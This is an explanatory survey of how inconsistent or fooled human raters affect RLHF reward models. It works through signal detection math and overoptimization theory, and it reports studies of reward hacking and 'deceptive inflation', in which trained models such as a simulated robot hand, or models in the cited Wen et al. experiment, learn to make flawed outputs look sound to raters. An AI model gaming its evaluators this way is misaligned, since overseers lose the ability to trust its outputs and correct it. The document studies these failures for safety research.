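An agreement rate of 68% implies that p is 80%. The same arithmetic limits accuracy on questions that have a true answer. A rater whose independent repeat judgments agree at rate A can be right at most ½(1 + √(2A − 1)) of the time, which is 80% when A is 68%. Agreement sets no matching lower limit on accuracy, because a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent but may have no sensitivity to soundness.

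### How consistent raters are

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order each time. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Depending on the scenario, participants gave an answer other than their usual one between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient.

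Ten participants in the ChatGPT study returned after three days to judge the same pairs of answers, with their earlier choices hidden. According to *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, chance could easily explain that difference, but the researchers used only the "much better" judgments, 291 of 821, for their reward model. Changing to "about the same" also counted as disagreement, so participants may have reversed their preference in fewer than 32% of comparisons.

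People were about as consistent on the least stable kidney scenarios as on the chat answers, although the two results look further apart. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions 68% of the time.

Signal detection theory predicts this pattern even for people with real preferences, because a little noise can reverse a close decision but rarely an easy one. Some changes may also be improvements. In the kidney study, some participants relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired, in which case a developer should trust their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone which had happened.

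Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels express no preference. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research, where it means an answer from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference, by contrast, is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Those considerations are real, but different ones may come to mind the next day.

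The researchers looked for examples in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of language models' answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a model's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Most of the rest seemed to result from careless reading.

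They chose the 44 cases for their large gaps, so the cases show what inconsistency looks like but not how common it is. Their wider search for nearly identical exchanges that one person had rated more than once is a better guide to frequency. In that search, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points. The split between non-attitudes and constructed preferences also depends partly on definition. They counted a large gap on a greeting as a non-attitude, reasoning that nobody has views about greetings. But the person who rated "Hello" may have had an unstable criterion, giving full marks one time because the reply was adequate and almost none another time because it was trivial.

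Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. It includes three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. For these pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The less consistent raters were also more lenient about harm. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the others, and when the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. A team that filters its raters for consistency may therefore make its labels stricter unintentionally. Part of the link may come from the scale, because a rater who puts almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Without an answer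 key, we can't tell whether the new verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

They argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. They also point out that retests don't detect differences in how raters interpret a question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, but both can still give consistent ratings.

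### Choices that people don't recognize

Psychologists have known since 2005 that people often fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the option they chose for the one they rejected, an effect called choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for this effect in preference labeling. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of model answers. For four of those pairs, the next page presented the rejected answer as the person's choice and asked them to justify it. In 91% of the 200 swaps, the person raised no objection, and many explained in detail why the answer they had rejected was better.

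An objection counted only if the person explicitly said the displayed answer wasn't the one they had chosen. Criticizing the answer was not enough, so some people may have noticed more than they reported. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected at the time but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

The experiment shows that a fluent justification is poor evidence for a label. It doesn't show that the participants' choices were arbitrary, because they chose before the swaps took place. The participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, which is more direct evidence that the labels are noisy.

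To find out how much harm unstable labels could do, Wu reversed a random share of the labels on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved a small model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, while a larger model's gap halved at 32.6%. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs barely moved at first, falling by only 0.9 percentage points for the small model when a tenth of the labels were reversed.

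Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. If raters favour an answer 86% of the time, reversing a fifth of the labels at random lowers this to 72% and halves the fitted score gap from 1.8 to 0.9. The favoured answer still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change. Random reversals act much like a loss of sensitivity in the raters, and a team that monitors only pairwise accuracy could miss this effect.

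Mistakes did more damage on close calls, where people are also least consistent. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

Wu also used the corrupted reward models for best-of-n selection with up to 64 answers per prompt. When half the labels were wrong, the selected answers were no better than random ones, but the corrupted models' scores for them still rose with n. This rise was expected, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of two, whatever the scores measure. Wu measured the real gain with a reward model trained on the original labels, so this test has the same limitation as the split-data experiment by Bai and colleagues.

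### A shift that raters might share

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider what would happen if working conditions pushed many raters in the same direction. They hypothesize that people under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They have no direct evidence that this has happened to preference raters, and the reports of strain they cite come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

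Their calculation shows why even a small shared shift would matter. If raters make a fifth of their judgments under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the more validating answer by 15 percentage points, two evenly matched answers would split 53 to 47. That gives the validating answer a reward advantage of 0.12. With a λ of 0.5, ideal training then raises the odds of the model giving that answer by about 27%. As with other shared biases, more labels wouldn't remove the shift. A retest under the same conditions wouldn't reveal it, because raters in the same state would tend to repeat the same choice.

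The paper makes five predictions and proposes an audit. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their total exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires records that only the companies and their contractors hold. With these, auditors could check whether labels drift within work sessions or change suddenly when the share of sensitive prompts rises, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. If the labels stayed stable, the hypothesis would lose support.

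Outsiders can test some of the other predictions on public models. If the hypothesis is right, when a prompt concerns distress or loneliness, a model should offer more validation and take longer to suggest practical steps, with little change on neutral questions. A model that is equally warm about everything would count against the hypothesis. The predicted pattern would not show that the raters caused it, since a company could have designed its model to behave that way.

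### Estimating accuracy from agreement

When several raters judge the same outputs, researchers can estimate each rater's sensitivity and criterion without an answer key, but not from the rate of agreement alone. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that high agreement doesn't guarantee accurate labels, because two raters who make the same mistake also agree.

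Low agreement can mislead too. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects the observed agreement A between two raters for the agreement C expected by chance: κ = (A − C)/(1 − C). Two independent raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of outputs. If half the outputs are sound, κ is 0.64, but if 95% are sound, it is only 0.25. Like accuracy, κ can therefore change as a model improves, even if the raters' skill stays the same.

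Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a better method for medical records, where doctors may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Applied to approval judgments, it treats the true state of each output as unknown and gives every rater an H and an F. It assumes that, once we know whether an output is sound, one rater's verdict tells us nothing further about another's. The estimation then proceeds in a loop:

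1. Start with a rough guess about which outputs are sound, such as the majority vote.
2. Calculate each rater's H and F as if that guess were the answer key, along with the overall share of sound outputs, π.
3. Use those numbers to calculate the probability that each output is sound, given its votes.
4. Recalculate H, F and π, weighting each output by that probability, and repeat until the numbers settle.

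Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The probability that an output is sound is proportional to π multiplied by H for each rater who approved it and by (1 − H) for each who rejected it. The probability that it is flawed is proportional to (1 − π) multiplied by the corresponding values of F and (1 − F). An example from Passonneau and Carpenter, restated in terms of approval, shows how the result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose a fifth of outputs are sound, and three raters judge one of them.

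| Rater | H | F | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.40 | Approves |
| B | 0.65 | 0.30 | Approves |
| C | 0.90 | 0.20 | Rejects |

The product for "sound" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and for "flawed" it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The output therefore has only an 11% chance of being sound, even though two of the three raters approved it. H and F also determine each rater's sensitivity and criterion. Rater C has a d′ of 2.12, compared with about 0.9 for the other two, and rater B has the strictest criterion.

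Agreement can reveal accuracy because sensitive raters agree more often than they would by chance, given their overall approval rates. Three raters with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0 vote unanimously on 47% of an even mix of good and bad outputs, while three raters who flip coins do so on 25%. Three raters can produce eight patterns of votes. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so only seven are independent, which is enough to match the seven unknowns: an H and an F for each rater, plus π. Two raters give only three independent shares for five unknowns, so the method needs at least three raters when each vote is simply to approve or reject.

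The solution always has a mirror image, in which the labels "sound" and "flawed" are swapped and every rater is worse than chance. Researchers choose the version in which most raters are better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter note that the method can't separate truth from falsehood if too many raters are reliably wrong.

The psychologist Lawrence DeCarlo combined this idea with signal detection theory to study people who score essays. DeCarlo (2008), in *Studies of a Latent-Class Signal-Detection Model for Constructed-Response Scoring*, applied the model to data from ETS, an American testing organization. As Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, explains, the model treats each score in the scoring guide as a hidden class to which an essay truly belongs. A rater with discrimination d perceives neighbouring classes as d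 apart and gives a score according to where the impression falls among a set of criteria. If the noise is normal and the classes are numbered η = 0, 1, 2 and so on, then

P(score at or below the k-th level) = Φ(cₖ − d · η).

If a rater using a four-point scale has a d of 2 and criteria at 1, 3 and 5, an essay that deserves a 2 receives a 2 in 68% of cases and a higher score in 16%. If the rater lowers every criterion by half a unit, the same essay receives a higher score in 31% of cases. The model describes this rater with four numbers instead of the twelve used in the Dawid–Skene method, but it assumes that the rater separates every pair of neighbouring classes equally well. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) later dropped this assumption.

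Park used this model and others to track the raters of a teacher certification test and a high school writing test from month to month, and detected changes in their scoring. In Park's simulations, changes in leniency had little effect on how accurately the model sorted the essays, while changes in discrimination had more. A model that estimates a rater's leniency can correct for it, but it cannot recover a distinction that the rater failed to make.

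Using these methods for preference training would require several judgments of the same outputs, but Wu notes that the standard approach assumes one label per pair is enough.

### A flaw that fools everyone

Latent-class estimation depends on raters making their mistakes independently, but they often don't. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which annotators marking names in texts tended to miss the same difficult ones, which raised their agreement.

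In the extreme case, a flaw is invisible to all the raters. Of 1,000 outputs, for example, 600 might be sound, 200 might have a visible flaw and 200 might have a hidden one. If every rater approves 90% of the sound outputs and 10% of the visibly flawed ones, they also approve 90% of the outputs with the hidden flaw, because those look sound. The votes then separate the outputs into two groups, 800 that look sound and 200 that don't, and the method treats these groups as the true states.

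| | Estimated from agreement | Measured with an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are sound | 80% | 60% |
| Hit rate, H | 90% | 90% |
| False-approval rate, F | 10% | 50% |
| d′ | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| c | 0 | −0.64 |

The method estimates that the raters are unbiased and have twice their real sensitivity. If three raters all approve an output, the method gives it a 99.97% chance of being sound, when the true figure is 75%. More raters would push the estimate closer to 100% without changing the true figure. Researchers might detect a flaw that fools only some raters, because it would produce a pattern of votes that two groups can't explain. But a flaw that fools every rater gets the same votes as a sound output.

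Optimization makes this failure more likely because it removes only the flaws that raters can see. Suppose training multiplies the odds that an output looks sound by 35, as a reward gap of 1.8 did in the earlier example. Out of every 1,000 new outputs, about 745 would be sound, 248 would have the hidden flaw and 7 would have a visible one.

The model has improved, but nearly all its remaining flaws are hidden. The raters now approve 88% of flawed outputs, and their d′ has dropped from 1.28 to 0.12, even though they judge exactly as they did before. With enough labels, estimates based on the raters' agreement would still give a d′ of 2.56 and put the share of sound outputs at 99%.

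The result is worse if the hidden flaw makes an output more attractive, for instance because a model that doesn't account for its uncertainty sounds more confident. If the flaw adds one point of reward and λ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flawed outputs by another 7.4, and the share of sound outputs falls to 29%. To detect this, researchers would need evidence other than the raters' agreement, such as a fact check or an error they had planted.

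## How optimization changes what the rater sees

In the hidden-flaw example, outputs looked either sound or flawed. If they instead differ by degrees in how convincing they look, we can calculate when training improves a model, when it starts to do harm, and how H and F change as it continues.

The model below is an original calculation that combines the penalized training objective with the standard account of a rater. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

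### Training against a fixed rater

Let u be how convincing an output looks to raters on average. Each time a rater judges the output, their impression equals u plus noise with a variance of 1, and they approve the output if the impression exceeds a fixed threshold. u also varies between outputs, with mean μ_S and variance σ_S² among sound outputs and mean μ_F and variance σ_F² among flawed ones.

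If the reward model learns u perfectly, ideal training multiplies the probability of each output by exp(tu), where t is the optimization pressure. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these raters' choices gives scores of about 1.2u, so t is about 1.2/λ, where λ is the penalty weight. When λ is 0.6, t is about 2.

If u is normally distributed within a class, multiplying its bell curve by exp(tu) produces another bell curve of the same width, centred further up the scale. Completing the square in the exponent shows why:

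tu − (u − μ)²/(2σ²) = −(u − μ − tσ²)²/(2σ²) + tμ + t²σ²/2.

The first term on the right describes a normal curve with mean μ + tσ² and the old variance, and the other terms do not depend on u. Each class therefore comes to look more convincing by t times its variance, and the gap between the two means becomes

gap(t) = (μ_S − μ_F) + t(σ_S² − σ_F²).

Training for approval favors outputs that look better to the rater, so sound or flawed outputs gain more if their apparent quality varies more. If both vary equally, the gap in apparent quality between them stays the same however hard developers train. If flawed outputs vary more, the gap shrinks and eventually reverses, so the typical flawed output looks better than the typical sound one.

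Flawed outputs plausibly vary more than sound ones, but this is an assumption. Sound outputs might vary more in a field where correct answers range from obvious to deeply counterintuitive, and training would then widen the gap between the two.

### Where the improvement stops

The odds that an output is sound equal the starting odds multiplied by the average of exp(tu) among sound outputs and divided by its average among flawed ones. To see how the odds change with pressure, take logarithms and differentiate with respect to t. The derivative of the logarithm of an average of exp(tu) is the average of u after reweighting, so

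rate of change of log-odds of soundness = gap(t).

This identity doesn't require normal distributions. When the gap is positive, meaning that sound outputs look more convincing on average than unsound ones, a little more pressure makes the model sounder. When the gap reaches zero, soundness levels off, and when the gap is negative, more pressure makes the model less sound. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version: as pressure increases, the average of any trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward among the policy's current outputs. For a yes-or-no trait found in a share s of those outputs, that covariance is s(1 − s) times the gap.

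The approval rate doesn't show when further optimization starts making outputs worse. As optimization increases, the average of u, which measures how convincing an output is, rises at a rate equal to its current variance. Variance is never negative, so the average never falls. Raters approve convincing outputs more often, so the approval rate keeps rising too.

With normal distributions, the log-odds of soundness change by

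(μ_S − μ_F)t − ½(σ_F² − σ_S²)t².

Suppose that, before training, flawed outputs are less convincing on average than sound ones but vary more in how convincing they are. As optimization pressure t increases, the share of sound outputs rises until t = (μ_S − μ_F)/(σ_F² − σ_S²) and then falls, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of convincingness before training for sound (S) and flawed (F) outputs. At twice that pressure, the share is back to its level before training.

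### A worked example

Suppose half the outputs are sound at first. Sound outputs have a mean u of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, flawed outputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the rater's threshold is 0.75. The peak then comes at t = 1.5/0.75 = 2.

Calculating H and F requires adding the noise variance of 1 to the variance of each class. At t = 1, the flawed outputs have a mean of 1 and a total variance of 2, so F is Φ((1 − 0.75)/√2), or 57%. The log-odds of soundness are 1.5 − 0.375 = 1.125, so 75% of outputs are sound.

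| Pressure t | Gap | Share of outputs that are sound | Sound outputs approved (H) | Flawed outputs approved (F) | All outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 50% | 75% | 30% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 75% | 81% | 57% | 75% |
| 2 | 0 | 82% | 87% | 81% | 86% |
| 4 | −1.5 | 50% | 94% | 99% | 97% |

Between t = 0 and t = 1, the false-approval rate nearly doubles while the share of flawed outputs halves, so the number of flawed outputs the rater approves falls slightly, from 149 to 140 per 1,000 outputs. A rising false-approval rate means that the remaining flaws are harder to spot, which can happen simply because training has removed the easy ones. The rise is not enough by itself to conclude that quality is falling.

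The false-approval rate is also a poor warning sign later on. It has already reached 81% when the model is at its best, and it rises by only 18 percentage points from there to t = 4, while the number of approved flawed outputs per 1,000 rises from 148 to 495. To tell the two phases apart, a developer needs to know what share of all outputs is flawed, which requires an answer key.

The same rater produces these results when a researcher calculates d′ and c from H and F, or shows the rater random mixed pairs from the current model:

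| Pressure t | Measured d′ | Measured c | Correct choices in mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | −0.07 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.72 | −0.54 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.23 | −1.00 | 50% |
| 4 | −0.73 | −1.93 | 20% |

The rater's threshold stayed at 0.75, but the researcher would probably conclude that the rater had become both less able and far more lenient. c fell because it measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two classes, and training raised that midpoint from 0.75 to 3.25. A falling c on fresh outputs is therefore weak evidence that raters have lowered their standards, although they may have done so.

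At t = 2 the measured d′ is still slightly positive even though the gap is zero, because the two classes have different spreads. The rater's choices between outputs are a better way to locate the peak than d′. In this model, training stops helping exactly when the rater does no better than chance on pairs with one output from each class, both drawn from the current policy. A team with an answer key for a few hundred such pairs could look for that point directly.

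If developers train in several rounds and use each round's policy as the reference for the next, the reweightings multiply and the pressures add up. Two rounds at t = 1 take the model to its peak soundness, and two more bring it back to 50% sound, even though every round looks equally gentle when judged by its own KL penalty.

### The most convincing outputs

Normal curves have no upper limit, so under enough pressure the most convincing outputs always come from the more variable class. Real outputs may have a limit to how convincing they can look, as in the hidden-flaw example, where no flawed output looked better than a sound one. More pressure there would shrink the gap towards zero but not below it, so soundness would level off instead of falling.

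The results of strong optimization thus depend mostly on the outputs at the top of the scale. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the same point about reward models. If a reward model ranks the best responses in reverse order, results can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapses as the divergence grows. Accurate ranking among high-quality outputs is enough to guide training well. A rater's sensitivity on typical outputs may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of heavy optimization. The outputs that matter may be so rare at first that a test set contains none.

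*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) demonstrates this with an exact model with only a few possible outputs. One proxy reward overrates two poor outputs that are initially rare. As optimization pressure increases, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then drops to 0.40. Under best-of-n selection, it reaches 0.68, then falls toward 0.10 as the selection settles on one of the overrated outputs.

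Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the turning point the "hacking threshold" in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They study a softened form of best-of-n, which usually but not always picks the top scorer, and show that its threshold lies where the covariance between true reward and proxy score is zero, which is the zero-gap condition again. In one experiment, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the responses it scored highest. Even when the error affected just the top 5%, stopping at the right pressure gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 samples. Their method for finding that pressure needs true-quality scores for a set of outputs, so a developer without those scores can't use it.

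Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem under which true reward has at most one peak or trough. That holds for the normal example above but not for every mix of outputs. Suppose outputs come in four levels of convincingness, u = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are flawed, sound, flawed and sound in that order. Their starting frequencies are proportional to exp(−3u²), so each level is much rarer than the one before. The share of sound outputs then rises from 5% to 91% at t = 6, falls to 9% at t = 12 and rises to 95% at t = 18. A fall in quality therefore does not prove that the best policy came earlier.

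The reweighting formula fails if u has a heavy tail, because the average of exp(tu) is then infinite. A heavy tail means that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no more useful than it. For example, an output with a score of a million raises the average reward by 10 if it appears once in 100,000 answers, and such a small change in the policy adds almost nothing to the KL divergence.

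They then looked for such tails in two public reward models. Scores for ordinary text looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens and found nothing dangerous. The best strings were so improbable that including one in 1% of answers would require 13 nats of KL divergence (the unit for natural logarithms) and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, but on this evidence heavy tails are not the most likely cause of trouble.

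However, light tails alone are not enough protection. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality can rise without limit if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. They also give a counterexample, close to the rater model above, in which errors depend on quality. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but they are large for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality and absent for all others. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large errors, so even extreme selection can't raise average quality more than one standard deviation above its starting point.

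### Overoptimized reward models

The calculation assumed that the reward model copies the raters exactly, including their weaknesses. Most research on overoptimization assumes instead that the labels are right and only the reward model makes errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose and later fell. Two formulas fit the curves:

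best-of-n: gold score = √KL · (α − β√KL)

reinforcement learning: gold score = √KL · (α − β log √KL)

Here α reflects the early gains and β the later damage, and both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. Similarly, λ in the rater model sets how far training moves along the curve but doesn't change the curve.

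Gao and colleagues also explain why simple noise can't cause the fall. If a proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normal, each extra point of score brings on average

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

points of quality. With equal variances, half of each point is real. Noise like this wastes effort but never makes optimization harmful, just as equal spreads never close the gap in the rater model. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to proxies that fail on outputs unlike their training data. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

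Fresh labels can repair that kind of failure. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by an amount proportional to log k. But if the raters find the flawed outputs convincing, the new labels contain the same mistake. Gao and colleagues identify mismatches between labels and what people intend as a separate source of overoptimization, one that their experiments could not capture.

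Later studies extended the curves but still used a model as the judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and found that overoptimization still occurred. When quality was measured by GPT-4's verdicts, the reinforcement learning formula fit these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

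Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given number of labels can support. In their theory, the largest possible gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to any one prompt. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Labels bring slowly diminishing returns, and squaring their number raises the limit by only about 41%.

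Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy. The pattern held when they added random noise that reversed a third of the labels. Random noise averages out, but if raters respond to u instead of soundness, the formula describes how convincing the outputs can become, and additional labels help the policy raise u further.

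### What real training achieves

Ideal reweighting is an upper limit that real training may not reach. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization, a method that learns directly from chosen and rejected answers. At an average KL divergence of 0.04, the model achieved about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have produced at that divergence. A second reward model measured the gain, so the figure is a rough guide to what people would have seen.

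A policy that lags behind the ideal may still reach the turning point, but at a higher KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning went through both the gains and the later damage at far higher KL divergence than best-of-n, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods. The t in the worked example is therefore a setting of the ideal objective and doesn't convert directly into a number of training steps.

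Choi and colleagues' main work uses real human ratings to forecast the effect of gentle optimization. For a small KL divergence, they show that the gain in quality is approximately

A√KL + B · KL.

A depends on the covariance between quality and proxy score in the starting outputs. B depends on how quality varies with distance from the average score, with a correction for skewed scores. The researchers estimated both from items that several people had rated. To test the forecast, they reweighted a separate set of items towards higher scores and measured the gain in other people's ratings. For article summaries at a KL of 0.10, the average gain was 0.215 points, and the forecast was off by an average of 0.017 points.

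They don't recommend the formula beyond that range, and even best-of-2 selection, at a KL of 0.19, usually falls outside it. A longer extrapolation can fail badly. In the worked example, A is 0.49 and B is −0.01, so the starting outputs contain almost no sign of trouble. Extended to a KL of 1.0, where the peak actually lies, the formula predicts that 98% of outputs will be sound, but the true figure is 82%.

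Choi and colleagues also define quality by other people's ratings, so a flaw that everyone mistakes for a strength would raise both the score and the measured gain in quality.

### When optimization amplifies a bias

Shapira and colleagues apply the covariance result to agreement with a user's false belief. At low pressure, optimization makes such agreement more common if endorsing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. At higher pressure, agreement becomes more common if endorsing answers have a higher average of exp(βr), where r is the reward and β is the optimization pressure. This average depends heavily on the best-scoring answers in each group, so the effect can reverse as pressure increases.

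In one of their constructions, every answer that endorses the user's mistake receives a reward of 1, while a tenth of the answers that correct it receive 3 and the rest receive 0. The model starts out endorsing the mistake half the time. Because the average correction receives only 0.3, light training raises endorsement to 55% at β = 0.5, where β is the strength of training. By β = 2, the few high-scoring corrections dominate and endorsement has dropped to 15%. A bias that grows under light training may therefore shrink under stronger training. If the rare high-scoring answers are flattering ones instead, the bias can shrink at first and then grow.

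The rate of change also depends on the factor s(1 − s), where s is the share of the model's answers that endorse a false belief. For a given reward gap, this share initially changes about 25 times more slowly if it starts at 1% than if it starts at 50%. The biased reward therefore has little to amplify in models that consistently give the correct answer.

To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues split prompts into those where a reward model scored answers endorsing the user's mistake higher on average than answers correcting it, and those where it did the reverse. They then applied best-of-n selection to answers from a different model. As n increased, agreement with the mistake became more common in the first group and less common in the second. The first group was smaller, but a developer who looked only at the overall average could miss the harm done there.

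The measured gaps may not be due to agreement alone. The researchers told the generating model to support the user in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other. The answers may therefore also have differed in warmth or confidence, and the reward models may have responded partly to those differences.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of each endorsing answer, just large enough to cancel the difference between the two groups. Applying it requires a program that reliably detects endorsement, including subtle endorsement through selective framing. They note that a policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to exploit its mistakes. They did not train a model with the penalty.

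### Raters who see only part of the picture

A flawed output can also look sound because the flaw lies outside the rater's view. In an early RLHF experiment, raters watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to grasp the ball. A more careful rater watching the same video might also have been fooled.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their rater makes the best of limited information. On seeing an observation o, the rater considers every course of events s that might have produced it and averages their true values G(s), weighted by a belief B(s|o) about how likely each one is:

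G_obs(o) = Σ B(s|o) · G(s).

Even with unlimited comparisons, ordinary reward learning recovers the apparent value, G_obs, instead of the true value, G. Training then favours whatever leads raters to believe things went well.

For any policy, the average apparent value minus the average true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Switching from the policy that is truly best to the one that looks best raises apparent value and lowers true value, unless the two policies are equal on both measures. This widens the gap between the two averages, so raters must overestimate the new policy more than the old one, underestimate it less, or both.

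When the first result comes with a rise in apparent value, Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation". The term applies whether or not the model intends to deceive. Less underestimation can also do harm. A child told to vacuum the house might follow the parents around and clean only the rooms they are in. The parents see all the work the child does, but the rest of the house stays dirty. The researchers call this "overjustification".

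For simple approval and rejection, the same arithmetic applies to any rater:

approval rate − share of sound outputs = false approvals − misses,

with all four counted as shares of all outputs. In the worked example at t = 1, false approvals and misses both make up 14% of outputs. They cancel, so the approval rate of 75% happens to match the share of sound outputs. By t = 4, false approvals have reached 49% and misses have fallen to 3%, and the approval rate of 97% overstates soundness by 47 percentage points. The theorem compares only the two best policies, so it doesn't say that overestimation must grow at every step. In the example, false approvals first dip slightly as a share of all outputs.

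If developers knew exactly what raters saw and what they assumed about the rest, they could in principle infer the true values from the apparent ones. Lang and colleagues construct cases where this works but ordinary RLHF goes wrong. It works best when the value of a sequence of events is the sum of the values of its steps, because a step hidden in one case may be visible in another. Usually, however, more than one set of true values would explain the same judgments, and developers can't tell which is right by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

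## Experiments on whether optimized outputs are harder to judge

In the worked example, training for approval made flawed outputs harder to spot even though the rater never changed. To test that prediction on people, researchers need a task with known correct answers, outputs from the model before and after training, and raters who don't know which outputs came from which version. Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Other researchers later found serious faults in how the team trained its models, though not in how it measured the raters.

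### Judging outputs from before and after training

The first task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The answer key came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

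The team started with two 7-billion-parameter models that it had trained to imitate example answers, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards. Two of the rewards were for reading questions and came from reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY passages and the other to Arena votes. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the team based the third reward on how its raters worked. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the raters' verdicts.

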